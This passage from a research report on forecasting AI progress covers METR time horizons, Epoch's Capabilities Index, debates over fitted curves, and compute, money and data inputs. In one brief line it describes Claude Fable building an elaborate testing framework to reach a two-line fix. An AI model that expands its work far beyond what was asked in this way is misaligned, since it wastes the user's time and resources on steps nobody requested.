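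All the figures in the table are within the 5-to-66-hour interval. The choice of method can change the estimate by a factor of two, but the shortage of long tasks creates much more uncertainty.

Within weeks of Version 1.1's release, METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the expanded suite nearly saturated. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least" 16 hours and warned that measurements above that length are unreliable. A plateau in measured horizons after that would not have shown whether progress had stopped.

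In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the Mythos estimate, Marcus argues that the suite is exhausted only at a 50% success rate and still has plenty of room at 80% or 95%. That is true, and the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was well within the range where METR has tasks. But the 80% horizon depends more on the assumed curve than the 50% horizon does, and other reasonable curves up to double it for recent models. A 99% horizon would need many more very short tasks, and a handful of broken ones could ruin the estimate.

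### METR's newer measures

METR returned to the problem on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer to complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

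Timing people is even harder on longer tasks. One attempt at a month-long task costs a month of a specialist's pay, and it produces no completion time if the specialist fails. Open-ended tasks also need human graders, because a program can't check whether a test design is good.

METR has also tried measuring capability in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models, with up to $10,000 per attempt, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

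This measure doesn't reduce every result to a pass or a fail, and researchers can extend it by raising the budget, without a new set of tasks. But so far it covers only one project, and METR considers its figure for the cost of human work very uncertain. METR drew that figure from interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, needs no human timings. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of results. Epoch AI treats each benchmark as one question with a score between 0 and 1:

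expected score = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50%. The discrimination parameter, a, determines how sharply scores rise around that point. METR's formula has the same structure, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But METR measures difficulty in human time, while Epoch AI has to infer it from the scores.

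The index can compare two models that have no test in common. Suppose, for example, that an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 73% on a hard one. A third model, released between them, scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. Let a be 1 for both benchmarks, and set the difficulty of the easy one to 0.

| Model | Easy benchmark (b = 0) | Hard benchmark (b = 3) | Ability θ |
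|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not tested | 73% | 4 |

The middle model's 88% puts its ability at 2. Its 27% on the hard benchmark puts that benchmark's difficulty one unit higher, at 3. The new model's 73% on the same benchmark puts its ability one unit higher again, at 4. The real calculation does this for about 200 models and 50 benchmarks at once, and also estimates the value of a for each benchmark. Most models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks, and Epoch AI requires at least four results before it gives a model a score.

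The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the page that explains the method, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 was at 2.7 before Epoch AI changed the scale. It therefore makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 23 °C is not 15% hotter than 20 °C. However, Epoch AI claims that differences between scores are meaningful, and that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

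The index has no maximum, but it needs a supply of harder benchmarks. New results can slightly change the scores of old models, because Epoch AI refits everything together. A specialised model may score low despite excelling in its own field, which is a drawback for anyone worried about a single dangerous skill. Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

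### Does any measure have equal units?

AI progress looks like a fairly straight line on a graph of ECI scores but curves upward on a graph of time horizons. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither axis is the right one. To say that progress is accelerating, a forecaster needs a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as one degree Celsius always means the same change in temperature. According to Lewis, no measure of AI capability has such a unit.

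A test score may not be proportional to the skill it measures, and that skill may not be proportional to whatever people care about. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is not necessarily 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. Almost all the value of an autopilot may come from raising its reliability from 99% to 99.99%, while a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs might be transformative even if it succeeds only 1% of the time.

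Lewis argues that the curve of time horizons is steep because the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, the horizon of a model that improved in equal steps would grow exponentially. On METR's suite, the horizon doubles with roughly every 6 additional percentage points of tasks passed. Research on how long people take to answer test questions also supports this explanation, since their times vary by multiples.

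Treating the horizon itself as a measure of capability gives odd results. Lewis gives the 50% horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as 293 and 719 minutes. By that measure, the 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. On the 80% horizon, the update would be 40% as large as all earlier progress, which is still hard to believe.

The ECI has a less visible version of the same problem. Its units come from the logistic function σ, which Epoch AI chose by convention. Under that function, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes as much ability as going from 88% to 95%. If scores rose in a straight line with ability, the first gain would take more than three times as much ability as the second. Epoch AI tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about equally well. Lewis accepts that this choice mostly affects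 fine detail, such as the gap between two neighbouring models.

A numerical example shows how the scale affects the shape. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. The example assumes that this holds for the 80% horizon and that the best model gains 14 points a year, so the horizon doubles every 5/14 of a year, or 4.3 months. The last column adds an imaginary benchmark on which an ECI of 164 corresponds to a score of 50%.

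| Year | ECI | 80% horizon | Score on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 hour | 12% |
| 1 | 164 | 7 hours | 50% |
| 2 | 178 | 49 hours | 88% |
| 3 | 192 | 338 hours | 98% |

Depending on the column, the same models show a straight line, exponential growth with a doubling time of 4.3 months, or an S-curve close to its ceiling. People may disagree about whether AI is "exponential" or "hitting a plateau" because they are looking at different columns.

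Nguyen and Fithian found that even a logarithmic scale of task length measures difficulty unevenly. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, while elsewhere it rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that passed through the 2-to-30-minute range improved rapidly partly because the tasks in it were about equally hard for them. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

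### How far the argument reaches

Lewis's argument undermines claims about the *size* of an advance much more than claims about order. Stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change which of two models is higher or the date on which a model crosses a given level. If a model becomes dangerous once it can break into a certain kind of network, the first model to do so crosses the threshold whether its capability is recorded as an ECI of 170 or a horizon of 20 hours. A forecaster can work without equal units as long as the threshold and the measurements are on the same scale.

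The choice of scale matters for extrapolation. If the horizon grows from one hour to seven hours in a year, extending a straight line gives 13 hours for the following year on an ordinary scale and 49 hours on a logarithmic scale. But the next measurement will show which prediction was closer. A scale on which past results form a straight line can be useful for forecasting even if its units have no deeper meaning.

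Some measures disagree for reasons other than their units. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Changing the units could not turn a flat line into a rising one. The measures probably differ because perplexity reflects only pretraining, while OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later training and reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the perplexity graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity.

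A sudden change of trend is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual curve, because smoothly stretching a scale can bend a straight line but can't put a sharp corner in it. Both the ECI and METR's time horizons seem to start rising faster in 2024, which looks like two independent signs of a real acceleration.

Lewis doubts that they are independent. Reasoning models arrived at about that time, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models are good at. The newer benchmarks in the ECI have about 1.5 times the discrimination of the older ones. METR's suite changes in a similar way, from single-step tasks in the easiest quarter to mostly multi-step tasks in the rest. Longer tasks magnify small differences in accuracy. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without error 36% of the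 time, whereas one that is right 99% of the time does so 82% of the time. Steady improvement could therefore appear to speed up once models reached the longer tasks, and METR's trend does turn upward near that point.

Other evidence fits this account loosely. WeirdML, a single benchmark with relatively low discrimination, shows no acceleration in 2024, and an index made only from mathematics benchmarks seems to show a weaker acceleration. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, since the same results would appear if progress really had accelerated just as more discriminating tests came into use. Forecasters who want to confirm a change of trend should therefore look for measures that do not rely on the same kinds of test. To judge the danger from hacking, Lewis suggests looking at actual incidents, newly reported software flaws and the price of cyber insurance, alongside the tests.

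## Which curve fits the record so far?

To extend the record into the future, forecasters must choose a start date as well as a measure and a curve. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index both show progress speeding up around 2024. Forecasters disagree about whether that was a lasting shift to a faster pace, the start of a continuing acceleration or the steep middle of an S-curve.

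### Growth rates on the two main measures

METR originally found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth looks faster when the calculation starts later, and faster still on the revised task suite of January 2026.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
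| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the top row uses the old estimates in both columns. The confidence interval for the revised rate since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. METR gives no interval for the rate since 2024, which comes from a few models over less than two years. If a start date is chosen because it gives the steepest line, some of that steepness will be due to chance.

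Errors in the human timings affect these rates less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that no human finished. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic timing error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and growth look too slow.

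According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the ECI since the first of them appeared in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Claude Fable 5 set the record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no model in Epoch AI's data from 1 September beat it. By mid-August the trend line had reached 164.5, two points above the record. That difference is within the 90% prediction interval, and an earlier record stood for longer, from December 2024 to March 2025.

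### An S-curve with its turning point in the past

The S-curve that Alexander ranked as the worst of its kind comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They took METR's horizons for 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a logistic curve:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the timing. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had rejected logistic curves because it saw no sign of slowing and because a fit to the early part of an S-curve can produce almost any ceiling. Ge and colleagues replied that the slowdown had already begun.

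Much of this disagreement comes from how the two groups measured error. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, which gives the newest models most of the weight. Suppose a curve is 20% too low for both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 162 minutes, and GPT-4, which had a horizon of 5.4 minutes. It misses by 32 minutes for the newer model and by just over a minute for GPT-4. These misses count equally on a logarithmic scale, but under Ge and colleagues' method the newer model's miss counts about 900 times as much.

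Refitting the same formula to METR's figures gives a ceiling of about 205 minutes. The fitted curve puts GPT-4's horizon at roughly 20 seconds, which is too low by a factor of more than 15, but the error is small in minutes and so hardly affects the fit. For GPT-2, the curve is too low by a factor of more than 10,000.

A logarithmic scale suits METR's measurements better than minutes do, because the measurements are about equally precise in relative terms. The interval for GPT-4 runs from 2.5 to 9.7 minutes and the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 75 to 348, so each extends about a factor of two either way. Fitting the curve in minutes makes its three parameters depend mainly on a few models from late 2024 and 2025, whose horizons happened to rise in nearly a straight line. There is still a case for giving old models less weight, since GPT-2 may have little to do with how progress works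 now.

### A product of two S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which reasoning multiplies the ability that a language model already has from its other training:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models that do not reason at length. The fitted curves have inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning ability. On this account, growth in base ability was already slowing when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the overall curve rising.

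They support the idea with a theorem about a simplified case, a product of k S-curves whose inflection points are α units of time apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

Long before its inflection point, each S-curve grows exponentially at a rate of 1. Growth rates add up when quantities multiply, so up to time 0 the product grows roughly as e^(kx). Each component that passes its inflection point soon stops contributing, which lowers the total rate by about 1. In this middle period the product is roughly

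f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

and its growth rate is about k − x/α, which falls steadily towards zero. After the last inflection point the product stays between 1/4 and 1, its ceiling. With two components that turn at times 4 and 8, for example, the growth rate is 1.98 at time 0, 1.00 at time 6 and 0.02 at time 12.

The theorem shows how a chain of S-curves can look roughly exponential for a long time and then level off. But the number of components, k, is an assumption. If researchers find another method as productive as reasoning, k rises and the plateau comes later. Ge and colleagues accept this and leave it to people who know the field better to judge how likely another breakthrough is.

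The theorem also can't reproduce the acceleration in METR's data. Every component of the simplified product grows from the start, so its growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's doubling times have shortened. The fitted model avoids this problem because its reasoning term switches on partway through.

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their average squared error on the 15 models. The square root of that figure gives a typical error in minutes.

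| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Product of two S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Product of two flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Product of two exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

These errors are in-sample, meaning the curves were scored on the same data they were fitted to. Extra parameters almost always lower such errors, and METR's exponential has only two parameters. The single S-curve is also the only curve in the table fitted by minimising squared error in minutes. METR's exponential was fitted by minimising error in logarithms, and the three products by maximising the likelihood of the models' successes and failures on individual tasks.

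The bottom row shows how much the choice of fitting objective matters. A product of two exponentials turns into a single exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's curve almost exactly. It scored eight times worse because its fitting procedure optimized for something else. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

### How the S-curve did on later models

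Later measurements are a better test. The table compares METR's results for two newer models with the single S-curve and the seven-month exponential, both refitted to data from the 15 models Ge and colleagues used.

| Model | Release | S-curve | Seven-month exponential | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.7 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.0 hours | 2.8 hours | 12.0 hours |

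The paper's data stop one model before Opus 4.5, although METR had published that model's result seven weeks before the paper's date. That result alone would not have refuted the curve, because its interval starts at 1.8 hours, below the curve's ceiling of 3.4 hours. The Opus 4.6 result is much stronger evidence against the curve, because even the bottom of its very wide interval, roughly 5 hours, is well above that ceiling.

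METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, did no better than the S-curve. Its forecast for February 2026 was barely as high as the S-curve's and too low by a factor of four. Astral Codex Ten mocks the prediction of a plateau because the next model landed far above the S-curve, but that model was just as far above METR's original trend. Forecasts with shorter doubling times did well. Starting from METR's revised horizon for GPT-5 in August 2025, a doubling time of 131 days gives 9 hours for February 2026, and one of 89 days gives 15 hours. METR had published both rates before it measured Opus 4.6.

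The product of two S-curves is harder to judge. Its projections stay close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then level off. That exponential gives a horizon of just under five hours in July, but METR had already put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May, so the projections were too low. This doesn't settle whether reasoning has since passed its inflection point, and METR's old task suite was too nearly saturated to show it. In November, using harder tasks, Kinniment and colleagues still described capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly.

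Ge and colleagues presented their curves as a way to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts, not as a forecast to rely on. They called continued exponential growth plausible and asked others to check which models predicted better as data came in. But they also wrote that the data do not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons" and concluded that the increase is plateauing or possibly linear. The version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although they repeat in the abstract that their goal is not a rigorous forecast. They were right that METR's original trend was fragile, but later results rose above it.

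### Four paths that fit equally well

Fitting curves to 15 horizons discards most of the data METR recorded. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, uses the results on individual tasks instead. It estimates the difficulty of each task, the ability of each AI model and the path of ability over time together. The model assumes that a task's difficulty is based on the logarithm of the time it takes people, plus a random amount for each task, because two tasks that take people an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI.

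The Bayesian method starts with a range of possible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow it. The author tried four shapes for the path of ability. On a linear path, ability rises at a constant rate and the time horizon grows exponentially, with an estimated doubling time of 4.3 months. On a quadratic path, ability accelerates. On a power-law path, its growth can speed up or slow down, and a saturating path is an S-curve.

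All four curves fitted METR's data up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) about equally well, but their predictions differ after that. The table gives the average estimate of when models will reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a month, and on tasks that would take one person 125 years.

| Path of ability | One-month tasks | 95% interval | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
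| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | | almost never |

The three paths without a ceiling reach one-month tasks within ten months of each other, a gap narrower than any of their uncertainty intervals. A forecaster whose danger threshold is near one month would therefore gain little from settling whether growth is exponential or faster. For 125-year tasks, the gap widens to two and a half years. At both levels, it matters more whether there is a low ceiling, which the data don't settle. When the power law was free to bend either way, the data favoured an upward bend, so they give no sign that growth had begun to slow. The saturating path remains possible because its ceiling can lie just above the longest horizons measured so far.

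The scores behind "equally well" also come from a fairly easy test. Each version predicts one result from nearly all the others, including the same model's results on other tasks. This tests how well it fills gaps in the record more than how well it predicts the next model's results.

A member of METR's staff replied that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that a linear path or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author then added the older models, and the four paths still scored about the same. But the longer record had a visible kink around mid-2024, and no single smooth curve fit it well.

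METR's staff objected more strongly to the post's claim that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The author had argued that METR's figure applies to a task of average difficulty for its length, and that the success rate on a randomly chosen task of that length would be lower because some tasks are exceptionally hard. METR's staff answered that they fit their logistic curve to all the tasks, including the hard ones, so it already reflects most of that variation. The author conceded that the original description of METR's method was wrong.

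The correct 80% horizon remained in dispute. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a random one. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, which gave horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the 5-minute figure was too low because the reanalysis treated rough guesses at task lengths as real timings, which makes tasks of the same length look more varied than they are. On the linear path, AI systems would reach 80% success on one-month tasks in February 2029 if the horizon is defined by a task of average difficulty, and in October 2030 if it is defined by a random task.

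### Testing curves on data they have not seen

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses expanding-window validation to test how well each curve, fitted only to earlier data, predicts later data. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fits each curve to the scores of models available by June 2024 and compares its predictions with the scores of all later models. It then adds the next model, refits the curves and repeats the comparison until no later models remain.

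The main measure is the error over the six months after each cutoff. Suppose a curve predicts scores of 150, 152 and 154 for the next three models, and they score 151, 155 and 158. The misses are 1, 3 and 4 points. Squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives an error of 2.9 points. Epoch AI chose the six-month window in advance, as a compromise between testing a real forecast and working with a short stretch of data. A curve with many parameters gets no automatic advantage, because the error covers only scores the curve was not fitted to.

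Epoch AI compared eight curves:

- a straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models
- a line that may bend once
- five curves that accelerate by different amounts, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date

It ran them on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index made from mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Because the METR measure is a logarithm, a straight line on it means the horizon is growing exponentially.

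Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

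WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. The result is weak evidence either way, since the index covers only about a year before reasoning models arrived.

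The comparison is strong evidence that something changed in 2024, but because none of the eight curves is an S-curve, it does not test whether reasoning models are approaching their own ceiling. The separate lines also benefit from hindsight, since nobody could have drawn one for reasoning models in June 2024, before any existed.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, with growth rising from about 8 to 15 points a year. That date does not rule out reasoning as the cause, because the analysis fitted two lines that had to meet. Such lines cannot show a sudden jump, so they put the bend earlier instead. On Epoch AI's newer figures, reasoning models started almost 5 points above the older trend in September 2024, and their line, extended backwards, crosses that trend in February 2024.

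The break could come from the tests themselves, since newer benchmarks may exaggerate differences between models, as Lewis suggests. The uneven difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks is a less likely explanation. It makes horizons easier to lengthen up to 30 minutes than beyond, yet growth was faster beyond that point. METR's original estimates put the frontier at 5 minutes in March 2023 and 30 minutes in October 2024, a doubling time of about 240 days. Over the next 13 months it rose to 4.8 hours, doubling about every 120 days. If the uneven difficulty distorted the trend, it probably made the acceleration look smaller than it was.

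### What a single break means for extrapolation

If progress changed pace once and then held steady, a forecaster should extend the line from after the change. Fitting a single line to the whole record mixes two speeds and treats the jump between them as growth, which is the error in METR's seven-month exponential. Fitting a curve that keeps bending upwards is the opposite error, because it assumes the 2024 speedup will keep repeating.

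The possible curves diverge widely within two years. The ECI trend stood at about 162 in June 2026. By June 2028, it would reach 174 if the frontier returns to its old rate of 6 points a year, 190 if it keeps gaining 14 points a year, and 204 if the yearly gain itself grows by 7 points every year. That 30-point range is slightly wider than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which were released almost three years apart.

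One break is too little evidence to show how often breaks occur or whether the next will speed growth up or slow it down. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR revised its tasks, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing the share of computing power that goes to reinforcement learning, and that this share cannot keep rising so fast once it is large. Ge and colleagues also treat reasoning as a temporary boost, but expect a plateau after it instead of a return to the earlier growth rate.

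Progress may already have sped up a second time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's own index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. If that estimate holds up and the faster pace spreads to other developers, even the post-2024 trend line will be too low.

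### Why the acceleration may not be general

The three measures that accelerated depend heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answer. It can easily run code against tests or compare a number with the known solution millions of times. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Choosing a promising research direction is one such skill. If reinforcement learning caused the break in 2024, progress on these skills may have accelerated less or not at all.

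METR's November results fit this explanation, since the models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. The results do not show that judgment has stopped improving, because a skill can lag behind and still improve quickly. In earlier work on other domains, METR found exponential trends similar to the one in software, but at very different levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster therefore needs a separate starting point for each kind of task and can't assume that growth sped up in all of them.

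For danger thresholds, the faster trend is a reasonable guide to hacking skill, because a program can usually check whether a hacking attempt worked. But it may take days or weeks to find out whether a laboratory procedure worked, so faster progress in programming is weaker evidence of how soon models will be able to guide someone through one.

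## What drives progress, and what could slow it?

A trend in test scores lasts only as long as the inputs that produce it. A forecaster can model those inputs instead of extending the curve, estimating how fast each one is growing, how much it improves capability, and when it will become too scarce or too expensive. This can give warning of a slowdown before it appears in test scores. But the forecaster has to know which inputs matter, and these changed in 2024, when developers began to rely on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

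Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, provides the first four growth rates in this table.

| Input | Recent growth | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 5-fold a year | Money, chips, electricity |
| Cost of those runs | 3.5-fold a year | What investors and customers will pay |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold a year | Chip factories, memory |
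| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold a year | Pace of new chip generations |
| Length of training runs | 1.4-fold a year | About nine months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Roughly 3.5- to 8-fold a year, very uncertain | Ideas, and compute to test them |
| Compute for reinforcement learning | About 10-fold between early OpenAI reasoning models | The whole training budget |
| Compute per answer | Up to 30-fold in an early reasoning model | The price of human labour |

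### Why steady gains need exponential spending

A scaling law is an empirical rule for how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows:

error = E + a × C^(−b)

C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an E of 1.9. If b is 0.1, for illustration, every tenfold increase in compute removes 21% of the remaining avoidable error, and halving that error takes about 1,000 times as much compute.

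Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, but no comparable law governs which new abilities appear, so a lower prediction error doesn't show what a model can do. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology made this argument in 2024. A forecaster therefore also needs to estimate how capability grows with compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* by comparing models of different sizes from the same family. The time horizon grew roughly as training compute to the power 0.454, so doubling the horizon took 4.6 times as much compute. At that rate, going from a one-hour horizon to a 32-hour horizon takes about 2,100 times as much compute, unless better algorithms supply part of the gain.

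Chips are getting cheaper, but not nearly fast enough to offset the growth in training compute. If compute grows 5-fold a year and a dollar buys 49% more of it each year, spending must grow about 3.4-fold a year, which is close to the 3.5-fold that Epoch AI reports. Five years of 3.5-fold annual growth would raise the cost of a training run from $1 billion to about $525 billion.

### Money, chips and electricity

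Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of the construction. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language news report, they invested $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion, meaning they invested more cash than their businesses brought in. A year earlier, it was $36.4 billion. Investors reacted to the four companies' results by selling shares, which cut the companies' combined market value by almost $900 billion.

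Borrowing fills part of the gap. The Italian report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, from LaC News24, puts bond issues by five large technology companies at $218 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the biggest data-centre operators could invest $1,163 billion in 2027. That would be about 56% more than the four companies' plans for 2026, if the estimate covers the same firms. With chips that provide 49% more computing power per dollar, that spending would still buy about 2.3 times as much new computing power as in 2026.

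Continued funding depends on revenue. A comment in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* sets out the optimistic case, in which the value of better models also grows exponentially and pays for the next round. Anthropic's annualised sales, which rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, support this case. The machine-learning researcher Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, doubts that most users will keep paying for improvements. Airlines never widely adopted supersonic flight, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the extra cost. Raffel also describes Claude Fable building an elaborate testing framework to arrive at a two-line fix.

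Leading developers have so far had room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the chips in operation. If they started from 20% and kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Sustaining 4-fold growth after that would require the industry to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect a "wall", because even constant spending adds chips every year and researchers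 can keep improving models with the compute they have.

Construction time is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use. Renting a few hundred chips takes almost no time, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. On this estimate, OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2035 instead of 2030. The slowdown has not appeared yet. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the estimate in 2025, and the company's president has since testified that spending would triple in 2026, to $50 billion.

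Electricity and memory are also in short supply. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects more than 10 in 2027. A gigawatt would supply roughly a million American homes. In April, Techzine's *Quarterly results* reported that Samsung expected the shortage of AI memory to get worse in 2027. Even so, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) shows that the computing power of Google's AI chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

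Developers have also scaled up by training for longer, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced the growth from longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

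### Data and better algorithms

Pretraining also needs text, and developers already use most of what is easy to get. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that they will never strictly run out, but that each further batch will cost more. For example, YouTube's 150 billion minutes of video would yield far less text than the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, with no new supply of natural text to make up for it.

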